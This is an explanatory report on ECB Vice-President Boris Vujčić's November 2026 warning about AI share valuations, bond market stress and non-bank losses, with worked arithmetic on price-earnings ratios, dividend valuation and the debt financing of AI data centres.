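# ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić's November 2026 warning on AI stock valuations and financial stability

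## What did Vujčić say in Dublin, and what kind of warning is it?

On 2 November 2026 Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), spoke at a Central Bank of Ireland conference in Dublin. He named three main risks to financial stability: high share prices at companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI), stress in bond markets, and possible losses at financial firms that are not banks. The ECB, the central bank of the countries that use the euro, set out much the same concerns at length sixteen days later in its Financial Stability Review, a twice-yearly report on risks to the euro area's financial system.

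The speech's title, *Integrated, open and resilient: Europe's strengths in a fragmenting world* (2026), suggests a wider subject than AI. The ECB published the text the same day. Fragmentation here means that tariffs, sanctions and wars are splitting the world economy into rival blocs. Vujčić had already addressed this subject as governor of Croatia's central bank. His *Growth and resilience of Central, Eastern and Southeastern European Countries* (2025) was the opening address to a Dubrovnik conference on growth "in a more fragmented world".

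Vujčić returned to the theme in Vienna on 24 November 2026, three weeks after Dublin. According to Borsa Italiana's *Bce*, a news agency report, he argued that openness and resilience are not opposites, because an economy with many markets, suppliers and sources of funding can rely on the others when one fails. He said that no economy can avoid all shocks, and that resilience means having the reserves, institutions and flexibility to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt. He probably thinks about financial markets the same way, and would ask how large the buffers are before asking when a shock will come.

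The Central Bank of Ireland holds a Financial System Conference each year. The organisers expected more than 300 industry leaders, policymakers and consumer representatives at the 2025 edition in Croke Park stadium, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial System Conference 2025*. The bank's press release from the day, *Effective and efficient regulation and supervision are among the most important contributors* (2025), lists the same mix. If the 2026 audience was similar, Vujčić was addressing some of the people who run the firms he was worried about. Ireland is Europe's second-largest home for investment funds, after Luxembourg, so losses at non-banks are a local concern.

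Prices could fall for expensive AI shares and in strained bond markets, and non-banks would bear a good part of the loss because they hold both shares and bonds. These are different kinds of risk, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three is the biggest, though the first two can fairly be compared. AI valuations come before "fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions" in the heading of the overview to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The heading gives no sizes or probabilities, so the order is at most a hint about emphasis.

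### The ECB and its Vice-President

The ECB describes its main task as keeping prices stable, and it sets interest rates to that end. It has also directly supervised the largest euro area banks since 2014, and it runs the system through which banks settle large payments with one another. Its role in financial stability is a supporting one. The EU treaties say that the ECB and the national central banks are to "contribute" to the work of the responsible authorities, which is a weaker verb than the one used for prices. The ECB has few direct powers over investment funds and insurers in particular, and a public warning is one of its main tools for dealing with them.

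Central banks care about financial stability partly because changes in interest rates work through banks and markets. If banks stop lending, or if nobody will trade government bonds at a sensible price, those changes do not reach households and companies.

The Vice-President deputises for the President, Christine Lagarde, and is one of six members of the Executive Board, which runs the bank day to day. All six also sit with the governors of the national central banks on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. In practice the Vice-President is also the ECB's public voice on financial stability. Vujčić succeeded Luis de Guindos, a former Spanish economy minister, whose eight-year term ran from June 2018 to the end of May 2026. An economist, Vujčić had led the Croatian National Bank since 2012 and took Croatia into the euro in January 2023. He signed the foreword to the November 2026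 Review and had been in the job for five months when he spoke in Dublin.

### Stability, shares and bonds

Financial stability is a state in which the financial system can absorb shocks and still lend, insure and make payments. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of it spreads until it harms the wider economy. Someone can lose half their savings on AI shares while the financial system remains stable. The loss becomes systemic when it forces people to do things that hurt others, such as selling unrelated assets in a hurry, defaulting on a loan or stopping lending.

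The size of a loss can be a poor guide to its effect on the financial system. American share prices fell by about half between 2000 and 2002, when the boom in internet companies ended, yet the accompanying recession was short and mild. In 2008 the trouble began in one corner of the American mortgage market. But banks and other firms had bought those mortgages with borrowed money, much of it in loans they had to renew every few days or weeks, and the result was the worst recession since the 1930s. A central banker can therefore learn much more from who owns shares, and whether they borrowed to buy them, than from high share prices alone.

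Non-banks are financial firms other than banks, such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds. Banks take deposits, and in return they must fund themselves partly with their owners' money, which absorbs losses first. They can normally borrow from the central bank in an emergency. Most non-banks have no routine access to central bank lending, and the rules on how much they may borrow or how much cash they must keep at hand vary widely by type of firm.

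The link between shares and bonds takes a little arithmetic. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Suppose a government sells a ten-year bond for €100 and pays €2 a year on it. The yield, meaning the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, is 2%. If investors later want 3%, perhaps because inflation has risen or because they trust the government less, nobody will give €100 for the old bond. Its price has to fall until the fixed payments amount to 3% a year for whoever buys it:

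price = 2/(1 + y) + 2/(1 + y)² + … + 102/(1 + y)¹⁰

With the yield y at 2%, the sum is €100, and at 3% it is about €91.50. For a thirty-year bond with the same annual payment, the sum at 3% is about €80. A bond's price determines its yield, and the two move in opposite directions. The longer the bond has to run, the more a given rise in yields lowers its price. Investors still get the full €100 if they can wait until the government repays the bond, but they take the loss if they have to sell early.

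A share has no fixed payments. What it is worth depends on the profits people expect from the company and on the return they could get elsewhere, and a standard textbook formula puts the two together:

price = D/(r − g)

D is the dividend expected next year, r the yearly return investors demand and g the yearly rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. With a dividend of €2, a demanded return of 7% and expected growth of 5%, the share is worth €100. If expected growth falls to 4%, the price drops by a third, to about €67, even though the company's current income is unchanged. The formula is crude, because no real company grows at a steady rate forever, but it shows why shares priced on fast growth are so sensitive to small changes in investors' expectations. Economists call such a rapid change in price a repricing.

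The same formula links Vujčić's first risk to his second. If growth stays at 5% but the return investors demand rises from 7% to 8%, the price again falls to about €67. Investors compare the return they want from shares with what they can get from government bonds, so a rise in bond yields tends to raise the return they demand. Higher yields can therefore lower AI share prices even when nothing has changed in AI. Share prices need not fall, however, because yields also rise when the economy is doing well, and growth may then rise too.

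### The Review of 18 November

The Review is the ECB's regular survey of these dangers. The ECB prepares it with the financial stability committee of the European System of Central Banks (the ECB and the national central banks of all EU countries), and says its purpose is to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks. The November 2026 edition has chapters on the economy, financial markets, banks and non-banks. Shorter studies cover topics such as the debt financing of AI and the presence of hedge funds in the government bond market.

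Speeches in the weeks before the Review is published tend to preview its message because they draw on the same work. Charts in the Review run to 10 November, eight days after Dublin, so the drafting must have been well along when Vujčić spoke. A second speech, the ECB's *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026), followed in Frankfurt on 16 November, two days before the Review. It was mainly a plea for more market-based finance in Europe, and it presented AI and government debt as threats to guard against. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), a Dow Jones report, describes them as "twin threats".

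The main judgement on 18 November was that AI valuations, weak public finances and geopolitical tension had together darkened an otherwise fairly good outlook. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Vujcic*, reported for Dow Jones that Vujčić called the risks to stability elevated. He was reassuring about banks, writing in the foreword to the Review that they "remain strongly positioned to absorb shocks", with ample liquid assets, spare capital and good profits. The ECB does not regard banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI assets as material, but it sees more pronounced weaknesses in some parts of the non-bank sector, and losses there could reach banks indirectly through their strong links to non-banks. Vujčić also expected that disruption to energy supplies could leave more borrowers unable to repay. The Review covers AI's cyber and operational risks, including heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers,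 separately from AI share valuations.

The Review also describes AI as one of the things that supported the euro area in 2026. Despite an energy shock, trade disputes and extreme weather that year, the economy grew by 0.4% in the third quarter, a figure from the Review that Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) cites. In the foreword, Vujčić credited two sources of support. Countries drew down their oil reserves, which kept energy markets calmer than they would have been, and optimism about AI supported markets, investment and growth. The ECB expects the first support to weaken as reserves run down. If investors then lost faith in AI, the euro area would lose the second as well, possibly at the same time, and would feel the energy shock more fully than it has so far. The ECB does not predict this sequence, but it follows from the ECB's account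 of the year, and it is a reason to take the AI risk more seriously than banks' direct holdings would suggest.

### A vulnerability and a forecast

Newspapers reported all this as a warning, and it was a warning about a present vulnerability: if prices fell, the damage would be large. Vujčić and the ECB did not forecast that prices would fall. The central sentence, as Xinhua quoted it from the Review, is that a "shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing", which describes a possibility and gives no date.

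Headlines can make such a sentence sound more definite. Xinhua's headline describes the risks as "looming", which suggests they are close. eNCA's *ECB warns of market risks if AI boom stalls* (2026), on the Frankfurt speech, keeps the condition. The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026) keeps the "could", though the article's opening line calls valuations "increasingly hard to justify". Vujčić's signed foreword is slightly milder, saying that valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", which are sometimes met.

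A made-up example may help to separate a forecast from a warning about financial stability. Imagine two years in which AI shares have the same one-in-ten chance of halving. In the first, households and pension funds own the shares without having borrowed to buy them. In the second, funds have bought many of the shares with borrowed money, the AI companies have borrowed heavily from insurers, and government bonds, which investors usually sell when they need cash, are already falling. A forecaster would give the same odds in both years. Someone responsible for financial stability would be far more worried in the second, and would be right to say so even if the shares never halved. A calm 2027 would therefore not show that Vujčić was wrong, nor would a crash show that he had predicted it.

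There is also a practical reason for the cautious wording. If the ECB's Vice-President announced that AI shares were about to fall, the announcement itself would lead some investors to sell.

In the foreword, Vujčić wrote that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings and that AI-related firms keep adding debt to their balance sheets. These claims about the present could turn out to be false, and anyone can check them against share prices, profit forecasts and company accounts. His warning that prices could drop if sentiment sours can hardly be wrong, since that is true of nearly any market in nearly any year, and a central bank that repeats it often enough will eventually seem wise.

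His third claim, which is harder to check, is that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". In circular financing, AI suppliers and their customers invest in, lend to and buy from one another. When a chip maker puts money into a company that then spends it on the chip maker's chips, the sale is real and counts as revenue, but it is weaker evidence of end customers' willingness to pay for AI than an ordinary sale would be. It is difficult for outsiders to tell how much weaker, and the profit forecasts that support the share prices start from those same sales.

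## How expensive are AI stocks, and can the prices be justified?

American shares in late 2026 were close to their most expensive ever by one common measure, but cheaper than their average over the previous ten years by another. Both measures divide a share's price by the company's profit, using profit from different years.

### Two price-earnings ratios

The forward price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. A $100 share with an expected profit of $5 has a ratio of 20. Investors most often quote the ratio for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US-listed companies, weighted by market value. On 5 November 2026, three days after Vujčić spoke in Dublin, the index's forward ratio was 17.7, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026), which cites figures from the investment analyst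 Charlie Bilello. The ten-year average was 19.1. FactSet, which collects analysts' forecasts, also reported the lowest forward ratio in more than three years.

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, is the price divided by average yearly profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The economist Robert Shiller developed it so that a single boom year or recession would not distort the result. In mid-September 2026 the S&P 500's CAPE was in the low 40s, against a long-run average of about 17 and a record of 44.2, according to 金融界's *欧洲央行副行长拉响“泡沫警报”* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. It had stayed above 40 since May. The only other time it stayed that high for several months was just before the dot-com boom in internet shares peaked in March 2000.

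The two ratios diverge when profits grow quickly. Suppose a company's real profit has grown by 10% a year for a decade and is now $100 million, and investors value the company at $2 billion. Next year's profit should be $110 million, so the forward ratio is about 18. The average profit of the past ten years is about $68 million, so the CAPE is about 30. If profit had been flat at $100 million, both ratios would be 20.

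The gap is wider still for the S&P 500. A forward ratio near 18 and a CAPE above 40 mean that analysts expect next year's profits to be more than twice the average of the past decade. (The comparison is rough, because analysts' forecasts usually leave out one-off costs that the CAPE includes.) Using the CAPE to call the market expensive assumes that the past ten years are a fair guide to what companies can earn, while using the forward ratio to call it cheap relies on the forecasts.

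At the market's peak in 2000, shares were expensive by both measures, with a forward price-to-earnings ratio of about 25 and a CAPE above 40. They were expensive even for people who believed every earnings forecast.

The forward ratio was also high recently. John Butters, an analyst at FactSet, put it at 23.1 on 29 October 2025 and found that the increase came mainly from rising share prices. It was still 22.2 in mid-January, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Profit forecasts then rose faster than share prices. By Bilello's figures, expected profits rose 34% during 2026 and share prices rose 7%, which is consistent with the ratio's fall to 17.7 (22.2 × 1.07/1.34). EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports that Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, found the same pattern on 21 October, with forward profits up 31% since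 the start of the year, the index up 13.3% and the ratio down 13.5%.

On an ECB podcast released on 15 September, Vujčić said that price-earnings ratios, including forward ones, were at levels not seen for a long time and might or might not prove justified, 金融界 reported. That is true of the CAPE. It is hard to reconcile with the S&P 500's forward ratio, which had been higher in January and had fallen to roughly 19 by October, though he may have been thinking of particular AI companies. In the Review's foreword, he put more emphasis on the "very ambitious" profit forecasts. That is the better criticism, because a low forward ratio is not reassuring if the forecasts are wrong.

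### How much growth a price needs

The dividend formula gives a rough idea of what ratio is reasonable. For a share with an expected dividend of €3, a demanded return of 8% and growth of 5%:

price = 3/(0.08 − 0.05) = €100

If investors demand a 9% return, the price is 3/0.04, or €75. If the company pays out 60% of its profit, the €3 dividend comes from a profit of €5. The lower price therefore reduces the forward ratio from 20 to 15 with no change in the business.

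A fair ratio therefore depends on interest rates. The S&P 500's ratio averaged 19.1 over ten years in which bond yields were mostly far lower than in late 2026, when long-term government yields in the major economies were at their highest in about two decades. Stocks trading at a ratio slightly below that average are not obviously cheap.

The sums are harder for a share that starts out at a high ratio. Take one that costs 40 times its yearly profit, pays no dividend, and will trade at 20 times profit in ten years' time, once it has become an ordinary large company. To earn 9% a year, a buyer needs the price to rise by a factor of 1.09¹⁰, which is about 2.37. Because each dollar of profit will by then fetch half as much, profit has to grow by twice that:

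2.37 × 40/20 ≈ 4.7

That means profit growth of about 17% a year for ten years. Some companies have grown that fast, but few large ones have. If profit grows by 10% a year instead, which is still strong growth, the buyer earns about 2.6% a year, less than a government bond would have returned.

In this example, investors earn poor returns for a decade, but there is no crash. A high CAPE is better evidence of that outcome than of a crash. In *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, an article for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Leger (2026) interprets the high ratio as a sign of lower long-term returns, not of an imminent fall. A central bank has little reason to worry about a decade of low returns, because people have time to adjust, but it does worry about the same loss happening within a month.

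### The profits behind the prices

Much of the case for AI share prices rests on profits that companies have already made. In November 2026 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. Ara's *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026) put Nvidia's market value above $5 trillion in August, and Alphabet's and Apple's above $4 trillion each. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia would earn about $261 billion a year, so a value of $5 trillion is about 19 times annual profit. Cisco, which made equipment for carrying internet traffic, traded at well over 100 times profit in March 2000, when it was briefly the world's most valuable company.

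Improving models and wide use also support demand for AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. More than a billion people use AI. It is still unclear how much customers will pay in the end, but AI companies have working products, which the dot-com companies of 1999 often lacked.

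The 2026 figures went against sceptics who thought analysts' earnings forecasts were too high. In December 2025, analysts expected S&P 500 companies to earn $309.22 per share in 2026, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025), which asked whether they were overestimating. A year later, that estimate had risen almost 19% to $367.07, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026).

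Analysts expect a further 16.5% rise in 2027, to $427.70. Over the past 25 years, their year-ahead profit forecasts have been too high by an average of 5.9%, and too high in 16 of the 25 years, according to MarketWatch, which again used FactSet's data. An error of that size would raise a forward ratio of 17.7 only to about 18.7, so analysts' usual optimism would not be enough to make this an expensive market. But the average includes calm years, and the error could be larger in a year like 2008, when forecasts had not allowed for a recession.

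The way companies account for AI chips gives a more specific reason to doubt the forecasts. Hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) buy a large share of these chips. If one of them buys $50 billion of chips, the chip maker books all the revenue at once, and perhaps $30 billion of it is profit. The hyperscaler spreads the cost over five years, so it books only $10 billion that year. Total profit in the index rises by $20 billion before any customer has paid for AI.

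If the hyperscaler buys nothing the next year, the chip maker's $30 billion disappears, while the hyperscaler still has its $10 billion annual cost for four more years. Profits across an index can therefore look best when investment is at its highest, and the forward ratio can look low at the worst time to buy. Nvidia's ratio would rise from 19 to 38 if its profit halved and its share price did not change. A supplier's low ratio depends on its customers continuing to spend. Profits won't necessarily halve, and the hyperscalers may well earn back what they spend.

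Concentration makes the dependence worse. The "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up more than 35% of the S&P 500's value, according to 金融界. If their shares fell by 30% and no others moved, the index would lose more than a tenth. The group only roughly represents AI, since it includes a car maker and a phone maker and leaves out Broadcom, which designs AI chips. Early in 2026 the ten largest companies accounted for about 38% of the index's value and 31% of its profits, so investors were paying over a third more for a dollar of profit at those ten than at the rest, a modest premium by the standards of 2000.

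### The ECB economists' post of August 2026

Well before the Dublin speech, five ECB economists compared the boom with the dot-com years in *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog dated 17 August (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They began with the CAPE for the United States and the euro area since 1980. The American ratio was close to its historical peak, while the European one had risen less. They concluded that a correction, or fall from high prices, is "likely". Vujčić and the Review say only that one "could" happen. The post gives its authors' own views and does not represent the ECB's position.

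The economists relied on history and theory rather than trying to work out what AI companies are worth. Railways in the nineteenth century, electricity and radio in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s all changed the economy, and in each case shares in the companies involved rose steeply and then fell steeply. The post gives two explanations for this pattern.

One explanation, published in 2009 by the finance economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, doesn't depend on investors being foolish. Nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and this uncertainty can itself raise a share's price, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid while the possible gain has no clear limit. The dividend formula shows a version of this. With a dividend of €3, a demanded return of 8% and growth of exactly 5%, the share is worth €100. Suppose instead that growth is equally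 likely to be 4% or 6%. The share is worth €75 in the first case and €150 in the second, so its average value is €112.50, which is higher than €100 even though expected growth is still 5%.

The risk to investors grows as more of the economy depends on AI. While only a few companies depend on it, an investor can own many other things and hardly notice if it fails. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt nearly everything the investor owns, so investors demand a higher return for holding shares. Suppose AI does well and expected growth rises from 5% to 5.5%, but the return investors demand rises from 8% to 9%. The share price is then 3/0.035, or about €86, so shareholders have lost 14% even though the company is growing faster than expected.

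The other, behavioural explanation is that overconfident investors push prices higher than likely profits could support. When they lose confidence, prices may fall further than they would have among calmer investors.

Andersson and colleagues infer that people should expect a correction whether or not today's prices are rational. This goes slightly too far, because they accept that profits may grow fast enough to outweigh the higher return investors demand, and one of their three sketched paths shows this happening. The list of precedents is also a little selective. Railways and the internet come to mind because they ended in famous crashes, and a technology that spread without a crash would not be on the list.

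They accept that such cycles can be recognised only afterwards, that nobody can know the timing in advance, and that prices could be much higher in future even after a correction. Their prediction has no date or size, which makes it hard to prove wrong, so readers should probably treat "likely" as informed judgement, not measurement. The post does not support Ara's headline claim that the bubble is "close to bursting".

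The post has stronger evidence on who owns the shares. Euro area households had about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through investment funds, and many may not know how concentrated those funds are. In a study for the May 2026 edition of the Review, the ECB calculated that around 70% of the growth in euro area holdings of American shares between 2015 and 2025 came from rising values and the rest from net purchases. A saver who bought a world index fund in 2015 and kept it now has a substantial investment in AI without having chosen one.

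European shares look less expensive. "Old economy" companies dominate the euro area's markets, and the economists saw little sign of excess in the region's digital sector, where productivity was rising and more companies were adopting AI. But European share prices have historically moved closely with American ones, so they could still fall if American shares do.

### The comparison with 2000

The November Review adds a different kind of evidence, the number of initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. Kitson's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* (2026) reports that the ECB noted a sharp increase in IPOs and warned that such surges often come near a market peak and can move risk onto less experienced small investors. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) summarises the concern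 as "late-cycle exuberance".

Founders and early backers know their company better than outsiders do, and they tend to sell when buyers are paying a lot. The Review's study of large IPOs also covers passive investing, in which funds copy an index without judging prices. When a very large new company joins the index, these funds have to buy it at any price. But a company may also go public because it needs money, and building AI takes a lot. A wave of IPOs in 2026 is weaker evidence of a peak than the one in 1999, when companies with hardly any revenue were selling shares.

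The ECB found in January 2025 that market value was significantly more concentrated than during the dot-com bubble. The November Review, as quoted by Xinhua, calls the concentration in American technology and AI companies "extreme".

AI companies' finances compare favourably with those of the companies that led the dot-com boom. Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident* describes an earlier assessment in which the ECB called valuations questionable but did not believe that a bubble had formed. The ECB pointed out that AI companies were very profitable, had little debt and had many other sources of income, whereas unprofitable start-ups had led the dot-com boom. AI companies have since borrowed heavily, which weakens the point about debt, but the point about profits has become stronger.

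*AI boom or bubble*, a paper from the asset manager Amundi, makes the comparison more systematically. It splits the S&P 500 into companies with and without exposure to AI, and the dot-com market into technology, media and telecoms companies and the rest, then compares valuation, concentration and price momentum. The two booms have a lot in common, but the paper finds no sign in AI shares of the "explosive" valuations of the late 1990s. Some caution is warranted because Amundi earns fees on funds that own such shares, though the finding is consistent with the fall in the forward ratio.

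Part of the disagreement is over what "bubble" means. The Irish Times opinion article *The AI boom is not a bubble* (1 January 2026) defines a bubble as a price above any rational estimate of future returns, which implies some mania. It calls AI a boom that may turn into a bust, because the irrationality is hard to find. This is a sensible use of the term, and the distinction makes some difference to an investor. It matters much less to the ECB, because a pension fund that loses a third of its AI holdings has the same loss whether or not the original price was rational.

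### How AI can succeed while its shareholders lose

The change in risk that Pástor and Veronesi describe is one way this can happen, and competition is a more familiar one. The November Review lists cheaper AI models and worries about financing as threats to the profit forecasts, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. This benefits users, but the effect on companies that sell AI depends on how much more people buy. If prices fell as fast as costs, customers would have to use about 13 times as much each year to keep the sellers' revenue level. So far demand has grown enough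 to double Nvidia's sales in a year, which suggests that people buy far more when AI gets cheaper. It is less clear whether model developers can keep much of the gain, because customers can switch to a cheaper rival that is nearly as good.

Chip makers face a similar problem. Nvidia keeps about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and that margin attracts competitors. Broadcom already helps Google and Meta design their own chips, and Google has taken on the Taiwanese company MediaTek as a second design partner, MarketWatch reports. If Nvidia's revenue grew by another half while competition halved its margin, its profit would fall by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of today's), even with AI spending at a record.

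Shareholders in other technology companies can also lose money if AI succeeds. Shares in Adobe, which makes design software, had fallen 38% in 2026 by early December, amid concern that AI tools will reduce the need for such products.

Cisco is the standard example from the last boom. People who bought its shares in March 2000 were right that the internet would transform the economy and require huge amounts of Cisco's equipment. The company's yearly profit has roughly quadrupled since then, but its share price fell by almost 90% in two and a half years and did not return to its peak until December 2025. The buyers had paid for more growth than even a very successful company could deliver. Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio is much lower than Cisco's was, so its price requires less growth to justify it, and the danger for its shareholders is that its current profit proves temporary.

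### The sell-off of 14 September

A fall in technology shares in mid-September 2026 shows how easily these prices move. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, had called on the whole industry to slow AI development, which brought them into conflict with the Trump administration. Investors began to question whether the worldwide expansion of data centres would last. On Monday 14 September, the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip makers' shares, fell by 5.86%, its largest one-day drop since 1 July, according to 金融界. The three main American share indices also fell. ECB President Lagarde said the same day that AI valuations were very high and that a correction was entirely possible, though nobody could know when.

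The likely pace of growth had changed, though no chip maker had announced lower profits. The share in the earlier example pays a €3 dividend, and investors demand an 8% return and expect 5% growth. If growth pauses for one year and then resumes, next year's share price will be €100 instead of €105. Today's price is therefore (3 + 100)/1.08, or about €95, which is nearly 5% lower than without the pause. That is close to what the chip index lost that Monday. For a company that investors expect to grow by 20% or 30% a year, a pause would lower the price considerably more.

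The developers' appeal was not the only likely cause of the fall. On the same day, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5% for the first time since October 2023, and oil reached $107 a barrel. Traders put the chance of the Federal Reserve raising interest rates that month at almost 90%. Each of these raises the return investors demand or makes future profits less certain. Chip shares fell most, which is consistent with AI news causing the fall, but they usually fall more than the market on bad days.

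The S&P 500 fell more than 5% between 21 October and 5 November, a period that included Vujčić's Dublin speech. Its gain for the year shrank from 13.3%, by Yardeni's figures, to 7%, by Bilello's. The sell-off did not turn into a crash, and analysts were not cutting their profit forecasts during those two weeks.

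## How is AI investment financed, and why does borrowing raise the risk?

For most of the AI boom, the largest technology companies paid for data centres with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 their spending exceeded that cash, and they borrowed much of the difference. Debt makes a fall in AI shares more dangerous because a company can stop paying dividends when business is bad, but it must still repay its lenders. If it cannot, the losses spread to people who never bought AI shares.

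Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do a large part of the spending. The figures below come from *AI融资快出现明斯基时刻了吗？* (李, 2026), an article by an economics professor that draws on research by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School. Capital expenditure is spending on buildings and equipment, and operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after its running costs.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Expenditure as a share of cash flow |
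|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | $252 billion | 38% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $603 billion | 69% |
| 2026 (projection) | $801 billion | $707 billion | 113% |

The gap for 2026 is about $93 billion. The companies need to raise more than that, because they also repay old loans, pay dividends and invest in AI developers.

The ECB expects the big American technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on Vujčić's Frankfurt speech of 16 November. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will be $4.9 trillion less than data centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Nobody can forecast AI revenue four years ahead with much confidence, so Gartner's figure is best treated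 as a scenario. If it turned out to be roughly right, who took the loss would depend on how companies had raised the money.

### Where the money comes from

Bonds are the most visible source of finance. The hyperscalers had sold more than $200 billion worth on the American market by mid-November 2026, which puts them level with financial companies as the largest issuers, according to Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. In July, Dina (2026), in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*, reported that the five companies in the table had doubled their debt to $350 billion. 马 and 黄 (2026), in *人工智能债务扩张未见尽头 AI科技巨头或存高融资杠杆风险*, note that Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, and they expect AI borrowing to grow again in 2027.

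Banks also lend, as do private credit funds, which collect money from investors and lend it directly to companies. These loans rarely change hands, so no daily market price shows when a borrower is in trouble. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described private credit's role as "rapidly increasing". The ECB has warned that private credit could become a larger source of losses if lending grew fast and AI income fell short of expectations, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

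Companies can also set up a separate company to own a data centre and do the borrowing, or they can sell shares. By October, another BIS paper, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), was describing a rising share of investment that depended on long-term debt and complex arrangements outside the companies' own accounts.

### What debt does to a data centre

If the owners of a $10 billion data centre put in $3 billion and borrow $7 billion at 7%, they owe $490 million in interest each year. Operating income here means the revenue left after running costs and a yearly allowance for equipment wearing out.

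| Operating income | Left for owners after interest | Return on their $3 billion | Return if they had not borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $510 million | 17% | 10% |
| $600 million | $110 million | 3.7% | 6% |
| $400 million | –$90 million | –3% | 4% |

Borrowing raises the owners' return in a good year and lowers it in a bad one. If owners owe $490 million a year in debt payments and income drops by 40%, from $1 billion to $600 million, their profit drops by 78%. If income drops to $400 million, they are $90 million short of their debt payments, whereas owners without debt would only have a poor investment. Indebted owners can cover the shortfall for a few years with money they meant to spend on new chips, but this leaves the lenders with a claim on ageing equipment.

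A data centre can also get into trouble even if all its customers pay on time. Suppose the $7 billion loan comes due and lenders charge 9% to refinance it. Annual interest would rise to $630 million, more than the data centre's $600 million income.

The short lifespan of chips makes this worse. If the owners repay the $7 billion in equal instalments over 20 years, they pay about $661 million a year. Most of that is interest in the early years, so after five years they still owe about $6 billion. Chips are the largest part of a data centre's cost, so suppose they took $6 billion of the original $10 billion. If the chips are worthless after five years, the remaining debt of $6 billion is backed only by land, buildings and power equipment that cost $4 billion. The owners would also need to borrow again for new chips before they had paid for the old ones. This is a bad case, since old chips can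 often still do simpler work.

Colliander reports that the ECB has found that AI debt runs longer than the useful life of much of what it pays for, especially advanced chips.

### Commitments outside the balance sheet

That finding comes from the ECB's *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026), Box 3 of the November Review. The study also found that eight companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic) had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, which they do not count as debt, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. That is well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies the same week.

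Leases account for a large part of this. A hyperscaler signs a contract to rent a data centre that somebody else will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler records the lease as a liability only when the building comes into use. The ECB calls such promises "debt-like in economic terms", because the company has to pay even if it no longer wants the space.

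Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the best-known case. Meta sold 80% of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value. 李 writes that Meta's own liabilities are about 43% of its assets, so the venture carries far more debt relative to its assets than Meta does. The bonds yielded 6.58%, and the rating agency S&P rated them A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

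Meta will rent Hyperion for up to five four-year periods, starting in 2029, and Beignet will pay its lenders out of the rent. Schmedders reports Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation that Beignet will have $1.12 of cash for each $1 it owes, so a fall of about 11% in its income would leave it short. The rent does not depend on how much people use AI, which reduces the risk of such a fall, but Meta can leave at the end of any four-year period. Beignet would then sell the property and Meta would cover any shortfall below an agreed minimum price, so the lenders are relying mainly on Meta.

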